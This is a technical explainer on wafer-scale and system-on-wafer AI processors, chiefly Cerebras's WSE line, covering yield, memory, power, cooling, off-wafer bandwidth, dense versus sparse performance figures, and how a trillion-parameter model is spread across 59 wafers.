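# Wafer-scale processors and system-on-wafer packaging for AI

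## The reticle limit and the ways past it

A wafer-scale processor is a computing device about the size of a whole silicon wafer, the 300 mm disc on which factories normally make dozens of separate chips. The American company Cerebras sells one for running AI models. Tesla developed a different kind for Dojo, a computer meant to train its driving software. TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, has a packaging method that lets its customers assemble their own wafer-sized processors. These devices are appealing because data moves faster and uses less energy inside one large piece of hardware than between many small ones, but they present problems with manufacturing, cooling and memory. They also complicate regulation, because rules on AI hardware tend to be written in terms of chips, and one wafer-sized device can hold more than fifty times the silicon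 of the largest ordinary chip.

### Printing a wafer one field at a time

Chipmakers print circuits with light. A lithography machine shines light through or off a patterned plate, called a mask or reticle, and its optics project a smaller image of the pattern onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. According to ASML, the Dutch company that builds the most advanced of these machines, the machine prints the pattern, shifts the wafer slightly, and prints another copy, repeating this until copies cover the wafer. That completes one layer. A finished chip takes a hundred or more layers, each printed on top of the ones before.

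One exposure covers a rectangle called a field, and the reticle limit is the largest field the machine can print. The size of the mask sets this limit. *EUV High-NA scanner to extend EUV single exposure* (van Schoot, van Setten and colleagues, 2016), by engineers at ASML and the lens maker Zeiss, gives the patterned area of a standard six-inch mask as 104 by 132 mm. The optics shrink the pattern fourfold in each direction, so the field on the wafer is 26 by 33 mm, or 858 square millimetres. ASML's specification lists the same field size for the *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i*, a deep-ultraviolet machine of the older type that chipmakers use for coarser layers.

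A bigger mask would raise the limit of 858 square millimetres, but suppliers across the industry have built their equipment around the six-inch plate. On the newest machines, the limit has fallen. These "High-NA" systems focus light over a wider range of angles to print finer lines, but this also widens the angles at the mask, which weakens the contrast of the image. To bring those angles back down, van Schoot and colleagues describe shrinking the pattern eightfold along one direction. With the same mask, this halves the field to 26 by 16.5 mm.

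The largest AI processors measure about 800 square millimetres, so a High-NA machine would have to stitch each one from two exposures. According to The Next Web's *TSMC backs ASML’s plan for bigger masks*, stitching slows production and adds a seam where yield problems tend to appear. In September 2026, ASML and TSMC jointly announced a move to 12-inch masks, with a pilot line planned by 2031 and readiness for production by 2033 (ASML, 2026). Chipmakers could then print today's largest processors in one exposure on High-NA machines, though a whole wafer would still be far too large for a single exposure.

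### Why factories cut wafers up

A die is one piece of patterned silicon. Narrow strips called scribe lines separate neighbouring dies and hold only test structures. The factory later cuts the wafer along these lines. Cutting divides a wafer of small chips into many products, but with big processors it serves mainly to limit the loss from defects, because a faulty die can be discarded without losing the rest of the wafer.

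Suppose that defects fall on the wafer at random, with an average density D, and that any single defect ruins the die it lands on. A die of area A then collects D × A defects on average. The chance that it collects none is also the expected share of good dies, which the industry calls the yield:

Y = e^(−D × A)

A realistic assumption for D is 0.1 defects per square centimetre. AnandTech's *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’* gives 0.09 for TSMC's 7 nm process, and Cerebras's *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025) uses 0.1 for the 5 nm process. A die at the reticle limit covers 8.58 square centimetres, so it has 0.858 defects on average, and the yield is e^(−0.858), or about 42%. An undivided piece of silicon the size of Cerebras's processor, 46,225 square millimetres, has 46 defects on average. With no redundancy to absorb faults, its yield would be e^(−46), or roughly one good wafer in 10^20.

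The formula is too gloomy about large chips. Bogdanov, Bogdanova and Dshkhunyan, in *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture*, trace that finding back to 1964 and give the reason, which is that defects cluster. A bad patch hits a few dies several times over and leaves others clean. The usual correction treats the defect density as something that varies from place to place:

Y = (1 + D × A / a)^(−a)

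A small value of a means strong clustering. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) favors this family of models for the same reason. With a = 2, the yield of the reticle-sized die rises from 42% to 49%. The yield of the undivided wafer rises enormously, but only to about 0.17%, or one in 580, which is still far too low to be commercially viable. Even that figure is probably too high, because the correction assumes clusters larger than the chip itself.

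The one assumption designers can change is that a single defect kills a die. Nvidia's H100 is an 814 square millimetre GPU, the type of processor that does most AI work. It has 144 cores, but Nvidia sells it with 132 active, so a chip can have several defects and still be sold. Cerebras relies on the same idea at a much finer scale, with spare cores and spare wiring across the wafer.

### What a boundary costs

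Cutting a wafer into separate chips works well, but a model too large for one chip has to run on many, and those chips must exchange data constantly.

Sending a bit along a wire means charging the wire, which takes an energy of ½CV², where V is the voltage and C the capacitance. Capacitance grows in proportion to length. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) starts from this relation and adds that in real links energy grows faster than length, because long links need extra circuitry to keep the signal going. Within a die, the wires are short and extremely fine, and thousands can run side by side. At the edge of the die, the signal has to pass through larger and fewer contacts. At the edge of the package, the housing that connects dies to power and to the outside, dedicated circuits have to drive the signal across a board. Between racks, it travels over cables. Each crossing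 adds delay and energy, and usually reduces the available bandwidth. *Switch-Less Dragonfly on Wafers* (2024) assumes 0.1 picojoules per bit on a chip and 20 picojoules per bit for a long link.

Communication across a wafer-scale processor can be slow. *WaferLLM* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that on a grid of a million cores, a message may need a thousand hops to reach the far side, so reading remote memory can take a thousand times as long as reading local memory. Software therefore has to place data near the cores that use it. A wafer-scale processor is better thought of as a very dense network than as one very large ordinary chip, and its advantage depends on programs that communicate mostly between neighbouring cores.

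### Three routes past the limit

By far the most common approach is to put several dies in one package. TSMC's version, CoWoS, sets dies and memory stacks side by side on a shared wiring layer, whose connections are much finer than those of a circuit board. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs each join two large dies this way. The manufacturer can test dies before packaging them and can combine silicon from different production processes, which matters a good deal for memory. Data still has to cross from one die to another, but only over millimetres. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* reports that TSMC already mass-produces packages of 5.5 reticle areas and plans to reach 14 and more by 2029. Cerebras's processor covers about 54 reticle areas, all of it processor silicon, whereas a CoWoS package also has to fit memory stacks within its area.

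Cerebras does not cut the wafer into separate chips. Its processor is a square of silicon 21.5 cm on a side, with 84 identical printed fields in a grid of 12 by 7. Each field is about 550 square millimetres, well under the reticle limit. The lithography machine still prints the fields one at a time, but Cerebras, working with TSMC, runs wires across the scribe lines to connect each field to the next. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) says that cores on adjacent fields can therefore communicate at the same bandwidth as cores within one field. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) explain in *Cerebras*, an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that every field has to be the same so that the wires meet at the seams. A designer therefore cannot reserve a few fields at the rim for outside connections or mix in memory from another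 kind of factory.

System-on-wafer designs start from the other end. The manufacturer cuts and tests the dies first, then joins the good ones on a carrier the size of a wafer, so a defect costs one die instead of the whole assembly. Tesla's Dojo and TSMC's system-on-wafer packaging both belong here. *MoEntwine* (2025) describes a typical layout, with computing dies surrounded by memory, and separate dies for outside connections along the edge. Cerebras's uniform grid rules out that mixture. Long wires on the carrier distort fast signals, so designers link each die mainly to its neighbours, and the result is a grid much like Cerebras's, with seams that are somewhat more costly to cross. Testing the dies beforehand does not dispose of the yield problem entirely, either, because the joining can fail too. If each of 60 dies bonded correctly 99% of the time, and the manufacturer could not repair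 a bad joint, only 55% of the carriers would come out whole. (The figures are purely illustrative, but the arithmetic is the same exponential as before.)

### Two kinds of memory

The route past the reticle limit largely determines what memory a processor can have nearby. SRAM is memory built into the processor's own silicon, next to the arithmetic circuits. It is very fast but takes up a lot of room. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked DRAM dies beside the processor in the same package. It holds far more data than SRAM but delivers it far more slowly.

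A GPU uses hundreds of megabytes of SRAM as working space and keeps nearly everything else in HBM. Cerebras's current processor, the WSE-3, has no HBM and gives half its area to SRAM. Xie and colleagues give the capacity of that SRAM as 44 GB and its combined bandwidth as 21 petabytes per second, thousands of times what HBM provides. But a recent HBM stack holds 36 GB, so a GPU with eight of them has 288 GB, about six and a half times as much as the entire wafer. The gap is unlikely to close by itself, because SRAM has almost stopped shrinking. On the most common version of TSMC's 3 nm process, SRAM cells are no smaller than on the 5 nm process Cerebras now uses.

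### Why producing text depends on memory bandwidth

Whether speed or capacity matters more depends on the work. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model consists mostly of large matrices of weights, the numbers set by training. It answers a request in two stages. In prefill, the processor reads the whole prompt at once and multiplies a matrix of all its tokens by each weight matrix in turn. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the previous one, so for a single request the processor has to read the weights again for every token.

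The processor also has to read the KV cache. Attention, the part of a model that relates each token to the earlier ones, needs two vectors per token in every attention layer, a key and a value. The processor stores them in the cache to avoid recomputing them. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares the cache to a private notebook for each request, which grows by one entry per token and which the processor rereads in full at every step.

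Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a processor performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. According to Xie and colleagues, multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes 2MNK operations and moves MK + KN + MN numbers if each is moved only once.

A weight matrix of 1,000 by 1,000, tiny by the standards of real models, takes up 2 million bytes at two bytes per number. In decode, the processor multiplies it by the vector of a single token. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the processor performs 2 million operations and fetches 2 million bytes of weights. The vectors add only 4,000 bytes, so the intensity is about one operation per byte. In prefill, with a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the processor uses the same weights for every token. The work rises to 2 billion operations, but the traffic, including the prompt's own numbers and the results,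 rises only to 6 million bytes, which gives an intensity of about 333 operations per byte.

The H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second and read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its HBM. It therefore needs to perform nearly 300 operations per byte read to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. The prefill example exceeds that ratio. The decode example uses only about a third of one percent of the chip's arithmetic capacity, and a GPU with twice that capacity and the same memory would not produce the token any sooner.

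Operators can partly solve this by batching, or decoding for many users together. One reading of the weights then serves all of them, and with 32 users the small matrix reaches about 30 operations per byte. But each user still needs a separate KV cache. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) calculates that as requests get longer, reading the caches dominates, and the intensity settles at a value that does not depend on the number of users. For Llama-3-70B, a 70-billion-weight model from Meta, that value is about 8 operations per byte with two-byte cache entries. For nearly any realistic length of text, the caches become the bottleneck before the batch is big enough to stop the weights from being one. Across the batch sizes and text lengths in the analysis, decode on an H100 falls short of the busy point by a factor of six to more than two hundred.

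This is the best case for SRAM, and therefore for the wafer. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) treats wafer-scale designs as the logical extreme of keeping weights and cache next to the arithmetic units. According to Xie and colleagues, the WSE-3 needs only 0.74 operations per byte to run at full speed, so even decode for a single user could in theory keep all of its arithmetic units busy. Real programs fall short of such theoretical limits, but not by enough to erase the WSE-3's large advantage over a GPU.

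However, all of this depends on whether the data fits in the wafer's SRAM. In Llama-3-70B, each token adds about 0.33 MB to the key-value cache at two bytes per entry. Xie and colleagues found that the median request in a sample of coding-agent traffic was about 96,300 tokens long. One request of that length would need about 32 GB, nearly three quarters of the SRAM on a WSE-3. Newer models compress their caches heavily, which reduces the memory needed. The weights of Llama-3-70B take up another 140 GB at two bytes each, and Cerebras spread the model over four wafers to serve it.

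## Cerebras: making one uncut wafer work as one processor

Gene Amdahl, who designed several of IBM's mainframe computers, tried to build a wafer-sized chip nearly forty years before Cerebras sold one. In 1980 he founded Trilogy Systems with his son Carl and Clifford Madden, a finance executive, and by his own account they raised more than $100 million. They wanted to build an IBM-compatible mainframe out of a small number of enormous chips, each 2.5 inches on a side. TechRadar's *Before Cerebras there was Amdahl* reports that the planned prototype would have used 40 of them.

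Amdahl and Anderson (2007), in *Computer Architecture and Amdahl's Law*, explain that Trilogy took its name from building every logic gate three times to survive defects. Engineers could test the copies and remove one or two bad ones, so a gate failed only if all three copies did. If one gate in a thousand were faulty at random, only one triplet in a billion would fail. But this roughly tripled the circuitry, and it would have done little about faults in the wiring between gates. Trilogy got stuck on the wiring because etching fluids leaked through its layers, a problem the engineers never completely solved.

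Heat, power and assembly also delayed Trilogy. One piece of silicon gave off the heat of many circuit boards, so the company had to develop new heat exchangers. It also had trouble depositing enough metal to carry the chip's current and bonding the chip to its carrier. Amdahl recalls that the team solved these last two problems, but late. Because some of its manufacturing steps were not standard, Trilogy had also decided to build its own factory, and heavy rain delayed construction. By the time three-quarters of a wafer worked, Amdahl estimated that a reliable full chip was another 24 months away, which was about as long as the money would last. Trilogy gave up and bought another computer company. Amdahl later said that if he had another chance, he would first offer a semiconductor company enough money to work out the unusual steps. Cerebras did something close to that when it went to TSMC.

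### Nearly a million small cores

Cerebras's processor is a grid of cores, each a small computer with its own arithmetic unit and share of the wafer's SRAM. On the WSE-3, that share is about 49 KB (44 GB divided among 900,000 cores). According to Cerebras's *The Wafer-Scale Advantage*, a core can read its memory in a single clock cycle. Wires link each core to its neighbours in a mesh, and data for a distant core travels from one core to the next.

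Each of the 84 printed fields holds about 11,500 cores. Xie and colleagues describe wires that cross the scribe lines and join one field's east edge to its neighbour's west edge, so the mesh continues from field to field. Software can then treat the wafer as one grid instead of 84 chips.

At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the wafer is expected to have 46 defects, or 0.55 per field. The chance that a field has none is e^(−0.55), about 58%, so around 35 of the 84 fields will have at least one. If Cerebras had to discard every field with a defect, it would lose more than 40% of the wafer and leave large holes in the mesh. But a core covers only about 0.05 square millimetres. If every defect lands on a different core, the wafer loses 46 cores, or 2.2 of its 46,225 square millimetres.

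Losing a core also breaks the path that ran through it, so Cerebras builds in redundant links as well as spare cores. When a test finds a defect, the system shuts down the core, routes data around it and replaces it with a nearby spare. WikiChip Fuse's *A Look at Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* compares this to the spare cells that memory makers have long put on their chips, and notes that Cerebras never gets a perfect wafer.

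Cerebras compares the 2.2 square millimetres its wafer loses to defects with the loss on a wafer of GPUs the size of Nvidia's H100. That wafer holds 72 GPUs, with 59 defects between them. Each defect disables a GPU core of about 6 square millimetres, so the total loss is 361 square millimetres, or 164 times as much. The ratio is correct but exaggerates the benefit, because 361 square millimetres is only 0.6% of the GPUs' silicon. The share of cores that customers can use is nearly the same, since Cerebras enables 900,000 of the 970,000 cores it builds, or 93%, and Nvidia enables 132 of 144, or 92%. Small cores save little silicon compared with a GPU, but a chip of this size would not be possible without them.

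The arithmetic also doesn't explain why Cerebras gives up 70,000 cores when it expects 46 defects. One likely reason is that a spare core helps only if the wiring can bring it into the right place in the grid, so there have to be spares everywhere. Some cores may also work but run too slowly or use too much power. Cerebras may also need extra spares for worse-than-average wafers, since every WSE-3 has to provide the same 900,000 cores.

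The average number of defects understates the danger of clusters. Clustering raises the yield of ordinary chips because it leaves more dies free of defects, but a wafer-scale processor uses the whole wafer as one chip. Cerebras concedes that a cluster could overwhelm the redundancy and disable the entire processor.

Cerebras also deals with some faults during manufacturing. According to Xie and colleagues, it orders a custom set of masks for the upper metal layers of each batch of wafers, with wiring that goes around the defective cores. One set can serve a whole batch because wafers processed together vary less than wafers from different batches, but it can correct only the faults that the wafers share. The configurable links presumably have to handle faults that differ between wafers, such as those caused by stray particles.

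The extra masks add substantially to the cost of each wafer, but the scheme seems to work. Xie and colleagues report that nearly 100% of the wafers are good enough to go into a server. Cerebras builds only about 8% more cores than it sells, whereas Trilogy had to triple its gates.

### Getting power in and heat out

The WSE-3 uses about 25 kW. Its circuits run at roughly one volt, so it needs around 25,000 amperes of current. If all that current came in at the edges, nearly 30 amperes would have to cross every millimetre of the rim and then flow through up to ten centimetres of very thin metal. Much of the voltage would be lost before the current reached the middle. Trilogy struggled with a smaller version of this problem.

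Cerebras instead sends the current straight into the face of the wafer. Xie and colleagues describe a stack of 12 boards that receive power at 50 volts. Each board lines up with a row of seven converter modules made by Vicor, for a total of 84, one for each field. Each module supplies about 300 watts and lowers the voltage to one volt just behind the wafer.

The voltage comes down so late because the heat lost in a conductor grows with the square of the current. At 50 volts, 25 kW takes 500 amperes, and the same conductor loses 1/2,500 as much energy as it would at one volt. Only the last short stretch carries the full 25,000 amperes. In the system for the newer WSE-3 Turbo, that stretch is 0.5 millimetres long, according to Cerebras' *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster*, compared with about 50 millimetres on a conventional GPU board.

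Nearly all of this power turns into heat, about 54 watts per square centimetre on average, which is not extreme for a processor. An H100 rated at 700 watts works out at 86 watts per square centimetre, although some of its power goes to the memory stacks. The wafer is hard to cool because it is so wide. Many air-cooled servers use a vapour chamber, a flat sealed container in which liquid evaporates above the chip, condenses further away and flows back through a wick. Xie and colleagues explain that across 21.5 cm of silicon, the wick could not bring the liquid back fast enough, and the chamber would dry out.

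Cerebras therefore cools the wafer with liquid that runs through fine channels in a copper plate. The flow is about 100 litres a minute, or 4 litres a minute per kilowatt, while the reference design for Nvidia's 72-GPU racks assumes about 1.5. If the liquid is water, it warms by less than 4°C, compared with almost 10°C at Nvidia's rate. The high flow helps keep the temperature even across the wafer, but data centre operators need bigger pumps and pipes to supply it.

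The water also has to be colder. It enters the WSE-3's system at about 21°C, whereas Nvidia's racks accept water at up to 45°C. Operators can cool water to that temperature without refrigeration for more of the year. Cerebras's data centre in Oklahoma City has a large chiller plant to supply the colder water.

Heat also makes materials expand, and a circuit board expands more than silicon. Silicon typically expands by 3 parts per million per degree Celsius and the board by 15, so a rise of 50°C makes the board expand about 0.13 mm more than the silicon across the width of the wafer. For an ordinary 30 mm die, the difference is under 0.02 mm, which solder can usually absorb. Xie and colleagues say the mismatch across the wafer is large enough to crack a conventional package.

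To avoid this, Cerebras puts a flexible elastomer connector between the wafer and the board, which keeps them electrically connected as they move. On the other side of the wafer, it polishes the copper plate and presses it against the silicon without attaching it, so the two can slide past each other. Cerebras had to develop the plate, the connector and the assembly tools itself, and it still assembles the systems in-house.

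These parts cost far more than the silicon. Xie and colleagues estimate that a plain 5 nm wafer costs about $20,000, excluding the custom masks. They estimate about $450,000 for the parts of a complete CS-3 (the system that houses one WSE-3) and its separate memory server.

### Four versions in seven years

Cerebras has released four versions of its processor since 2019, all measuring 46,225 square millimetres. In the table below, the figures for the last three versions come from ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System* (2026), and most of those for the first come from *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems*.

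| | WSE-1 (2019) | WSE-2 (2021) | WSE-3 (2024) | WSE-3 Turbo (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC process | 16 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm | 5 nm |
| Transistors | 1.2 trillion | 2.6 trillion | 4 trillion | 4 trillion |
| Enabled cores | 400,000 | 850,000 | 900,000 | 900,000 |
| SRAM | 18 GB | 40 GB | 44 GB | 44 GB |
| SRAM bandwidth | 9 PB/s | 20 PB/s | 21 PB/s | 43 PB/s |
| Power | – | 23 kW | 23–27 kW | 42–54 kW (estimates) |

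The power figures are imprecise, partly because some describe the wafer and others the whole system. Cerebras gives a peak of 23 kW for the whole CS-3 system, which is hard to reconcile with the 25 kW that Xie and colleagues attribute to the wafer alone.

The move from 16 nm to 7 nm more than doubled both the number of cores and the amount of memory. The move to 5 nm increased the number of transistors by about half, but SRAM grew by only 10%, from 40 GB to 44 GB, because SRAM cells had nearly stopped shrinking. Most of the extra transistors seem to have gone into arithmetic. The Next Platform reports that each WSE-3 core works on eight 16-bit numbers at once, up from four in the earlier cores.

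This made the processor less heavily weighted toward memory than its predecessor. Gwennap, in *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture*, calculates that each multiplying unit on the WSE-2 could access 12 KB of stored data at full speed, compared with 128 bytes on Nvidia's Hopper GPU, the generation that includes the H100. The WSE-3 has twice as many units per core and about the same memory, which leaves roughly 6 KB per unit, still far more than the GPU has.

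The WSE-3 Turbo, which Cerebras announced as a new processor in August 2026, uses the same silicon as the WSE-3. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) describes it as the 5 nm WSE-3 running at twice the clock speed. The specifications support this, since the transistors, cores and SRAM have not changed, while the rates of calculation and data movement have all doubled. The Register estimates that the clock went from about 1.4 to 2.8 GHz, as cited in The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system*.

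Doubling the clock speed usually more than doubles the power. At a fixed voltage, twice as many switches per second use twice the power, but faster switching normally also needs a higher voltage, and the energy per switch is proportional to the square of the voltage. Cerebras (2026) says the new system can deliver twice as much power to each wafer, and ServeTheHome infers from this that the Turbo uses about 54 kW. Xie, Shan and Chu estimate that a rack of three Turbos uses 125 to 135 kW, or 42 to 45 kW per wafer even with supporting equipment included.

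On either estimate, the Turbo avoids most of the usual penalty. The original WSE-3's transistors could have run faster, but power delivery and cooling probably limited them. Xie, Shan and Chu expect the Turbo's hardware itself to improve performance per watt only slightly, if at all. Cerebras advertises up to ten times more throughput per watt than the CS-3, so that gain must depend largely on how operators use the system, such as leaving the prefill stage to other processors.

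### Why 125 petaflop/s is not the dense figure

Cerebras (2024) announced the WSE-3 with "125 petaflops of peak AI performance", but it counts operations that the processor skips as if they had been performed. Many of the weights in a neural network can be zero, especially if its developers remove the less important ones during or after training. Multiplying by zero wastes time, and the cores can skip these multiplications wherever the zeros occur, an ability known as unstructured sparsity.

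The dense rate, which assumes no skipping, is far lower. Xie and colleagues give 15.6 petaflop/s for 16-bit arithmetic, dividing 125 by 8 because they assume that only one weight in eight is nonzero. The Next Platform divides by 10 to get 12.5. For the Turbo, The Next Web gives 25 petaflop/s dense and 250 sparse, which is also a ratio of ten to one. A ratio of eight to one would give a dense rate of 31.

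The factor of ten probably comes from the WSE-2, which had an advertised rate of 75 petaflop/s and, according to Gwennap, a dense rate of 7.5 petaflop/s. There is no obvious reason for the same ratio to hold for the WSE-3, which has a different arithmetic unit.

Xie and colleagues point out that Cerebras's public marketing gives no dense rate. The closest Cerebras comes to an official divisor is in its 2024 announcement, where it says that its support for unstructured sparsity speeds up training "by up to 8x". That fits a ratio of eight, but it describes training time, and Cerebras does not explain there how it arrived at 125.

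The hardware offers another way to check. The peak dense rate of such a processor is:

cores × numbers per core handled at once × 2 × clock speed

The factor of 2 is there because each step includes a multiplication and an addition. The WSE-2 has 850,000 cores that each handle four numbers at a time, so a rate of 7.5 petaflop/s implies a clock of about 1.1 GHz. The WSE-3 has 900,000 cores that each handle eight. At the same clock, its dense rate would be 15.8 petaflop/s, close to 15.6. A rate of 12.5 would mean that Cerebras had slowed the clock to 0.87 GHz, and nothing suggests that it did. SRAM bandwidth per core stayed almost the same, which points to a similar clock. Cerebras also says that the WSE-3 has twice the performance of the WSE-2, and 15.6 is about twice 7.5, while 12.5 is only 1.7 times 7.5.

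So 15.6 petaflop/s is the better estimate for the WSE-3, and about 31 for the Turbo. But The Register estimates that the WSE-3 runs at 1.4 GHz, and at that speed the same formula would give 20 petaflop/s, more than both published figures. Either that clock speed is too high or the cores do less per cycle than The Next Platform describes.

With dense figures for both, a rack of two CS-3s reaches about 31 petaflop/s and a rack of 32 H100s reaches 32. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* reports an advantage of 7.8 times for Cerebras because it compares the sparse figure for the CS-3s, 250 petaflop/s, with the dense figure for the H100s.

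A network with enough zeros would recover some of the benefit. The Next Platform puts the gain from sparsity at 2 to 10 times, depending on the data. Only the dense rate matters for a model whose weights are nearly all nonzero.

Even the dense rate is high for a single device, but it is low for the amount of silicon. The WSE-3 performs about 0.34 teraflop/s per square millimetre, and the H100 about 1.2. Half of the wafer is SRAM, which accounts for part of the gap. Xie and colleagues attribute the low density to the small cores, which are also what makes defects harmless. A GPU core can devote much of its area to large blocks of multipliers, while Cerebras has to repeat the control circuits and mesh connections every 0.05 square millimetres.

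Gwennap writes that Cerebras withheld its dense figures for years because they compared badly with leading GPUs per watt and per unit of area, but adds that memory limits most large networks anyway. That point is fair for decode, because a GPU leaves most of its arithmetic capacity idle at that stage, but it is much weaker for prefill.

### Why so little data can leave the wafer

The WSE-3's cores can read its entire 44 GB of SRAM in about 2 microseconds. Sending that much data off the wafer takes about 0.3 seconds, or about 140,000 times as long, because the off-wafer bandwidth is only 1.2 terabits (150 GB) per second. That is 0.17 GB per second for each millimetre of the wafer's edge. Xie and colleagues calculate that Nvidia's chips have about 130 times as much bandwidth per millimetre of edge.

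Cerebras's networking limit comes largely from the wafer's identical fields. Most large chips send data out through circuits called SerDes, which combine the signals of many slow wires into a few very fast ones. These circuits have to be near an edge, where they can connect to the outside. A GPU designer places them there and uses the middle of the die for other things. Cerebras cannot do this, because whatever it puts in one field appears in all 84. If it added SerDes along the top of every field, only the 12 fields in the top row could use them. Those in the other 72 would be in the middle of the wafer with nothing to connect to.

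A rough estimate shows how much area this would take. Xie and colleagues put the size of a SerDes at 5 nm at 1 to 3 square millimetres. They also mention the LP30, a chip from the AI hardware company Groq, which has 96 SerDes lanes and a total bandwidth of 9.6 terabits per second. To fit 96 lanes along the top of the wafer, each field would need eight. At 2 square millimetres a lane, they would take up 16 of the field's 550 square millimetres, or about 3%. Cerebras could probably spare that area, even with six-sevenths of the lanes unused, and the wafer would have eight times the WSE-3's bandwidth. Matching Nvidia's density on all four sides, however, would take up about 60% of every field.

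Besides taking up area, each SerDes leaves a hole in the mesh, so data has to take a longer path around it. The circuits are partly analog and need a margin of empty silicon to separate them from nearby digital logic. If Cerebras added enough of them, it would lose some of the fast communication across the wafer that was the reason for leaving it uncut.

Xie and colleagues consider it unworkable to print different fields at the wafer's rim, because the factory would have to swap masks on a half-finished wafer and still line up every wire that crosses a seam. This is a judgment about manufacturing risk, not a physical law, but Cerebras has used identical fields in every version so far.

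Instead, Cerebras brings many slower parallel signals out at the edges. Programmable chips beside the wafer convert them to Ethernet, the standard networking technology in data centres. These signals follow the wafer's clock, which is why the Turbo's off-wafer bandwidth doubled to 2.4 terabits per second without a change to the silicon. The CS-4 rack, which holds three Turbos, can link its wafers directly rather than through a switch.

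This limit matters less for training than for single-user decode. Cerebras originally sold its systems mainly for training, and for the largest models it kept the weights in an external memory unit called MemoryX and streamed them onto the wafer as needed. A slow stream may be enough for training, because the processor can use each weight for many tokens before it needs the next one. In decode for a single user, it uses each weight once per token. Streaming the 140 GB of weights in Llama-3-70B at 150 GB per second would take 0.93 seconds, so the user would get about one token a second. The weights therefore have to stay on the wafer for fast decode, and Cerebras has to divide a large model among several wafers that exchange only the much smaller intermediate results.

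### Stacking another wafer on top

SRAM and off-wafer connections compete for space on the wafer. Cerebras plans to get around this by stacking another wafer on the processor. Xie and colleagues describe two designs. One would add a wafer of DRAM, the memory used in HBM stacks, and the other a wafer of optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light. Both depend on hybrid bonding, which joins the metal contacts of two wafers directly, without solder, and so allows a very large number of short connections between them.

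With an optical wafer, data would leave through the face of the processor instead of its edges, so a field in the middle could send data out as easily as one at the rim. The fields could then stay identical without leaving most of their outside connections unusable. Cerebras is developing such a wafer with Ranovus, which makes optical links.

However, optical parts are sensitive to temperature, and these would sit directly against a processor that produces tens of kilowatts of heat. Cerebras would also have to align optical fibres precisely with the wafer, which is still difficult for ordinary chips. The processor now takes in power through one face and gives off heat through the other, so any second wafer would have to sit in the path of either the power or the heat.

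Cerebras told Xie and colleagues that language models can do without the extra bandwidth, and that it is developing the optical wafer for scientific computing. Xie, Shan and Chu at least partly disagree, arguing that delay and limited bandwidth between wafers still rule out some ways of dividing up a model, such as spreading one layer's experts (specialised sub-networks, only a few of which are used for each token) over several wafers.

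Stacked DRAM is further along, in that Cerebras has assigned it to a product. ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes the roadmap the company presented at that chip industry conference. The CS-5 is due in 2027 with a new processor, and Cerebras promises up to 10,000 tokens per second per user. The CS-6 is to follow later in the decade with DRAM stacked on the wafer. ServeTheHome infers that Cerebras will then reduce the SRAM to make room for more arithmetic hardware, and that the DRAM will make up the lost capacity.

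That could fix the memory shortage, but DRAM is slower than SRAM, so it would also risk slowing decode, where the wafer has its biggest advantage. A stacked wafer could have far more connections than an HBM stack beside a GPU, so its bandwidth might fall between that of HBM and that of the wafer's SRAM. Cerebras has given few details.

Manufacturing is the other uncertainty. Factories already bond whole wafers together, but they normally cut them into separate chips afterwards and can discard the bad ones. Cerebras would have to use the entire bonded pair, so a bad bond could waste two complete wafers, whereas a defective core affects only 0.05 square millimetres. Xie and colleagues doubt both the timeline and the feasibility because heat would cause mechanical stress and flaws can arise as the bond spreads across the wafer.

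## Cerebras in service: a three-trillion-parameter model on 59 wafers

Stacked memory is still some years away, so for now Cerebras serves large models by spreading them over many wafers. Chieng (2026) explains the method on the company's behalf in *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras*. Her example is Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. The calculation is illustrative, and Chieng does not say that Cerebras runs K3 in exactly this way. Cerebras does serve models of this class, however. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* reports that the company put its first trillion-parameter open-weight model, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6, into production in 2026. ServeTheHome reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also runs on CS-3 systems.

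### Dividing the weights

Chieng rounds K3 to 3 trillion weights and stores each in 4 bits, or half a byte. The model has 93 layers, the successive steps through which it processes each token:

3 trillion weights × 0.5 bytes = 1.5 TB

1.5 TB / 93 layers ≈ 16 GB per layer

In 24 of the layers, the model uses full attention, with a KV cache that grows with every token. (Chieng calls these "dense" layers.) The other 69 use linear attention, which keeps a small record of fixed size for each request, however long the text. Two linear-attention layers take up 32 GB, so they can share a 44 GB wafer. Each full-attention layer gets a wafer to itself, which leaves 28 GB for the cache:

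69 / 2 = 34.5, rounded up to 35 wafers

35 + 24 = 59 wafers

Together, 59 wafers have 2.6 TB of SRAM, and the weights fill 58% of it.

A more precise estimate of the model's size still gives 59 wafers. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* reports 2.8 trillion weights, slightly fewer than Chieng assumes, but also notes that Moonshot compresses only some of them to 4 bits. These are the experts' weights, which number about 2.7 trillion. If everything else takes two bytes per weight, the total is about 1.6 TB, or 17 GB per layer, and two layers of that size still fit on one wafer.

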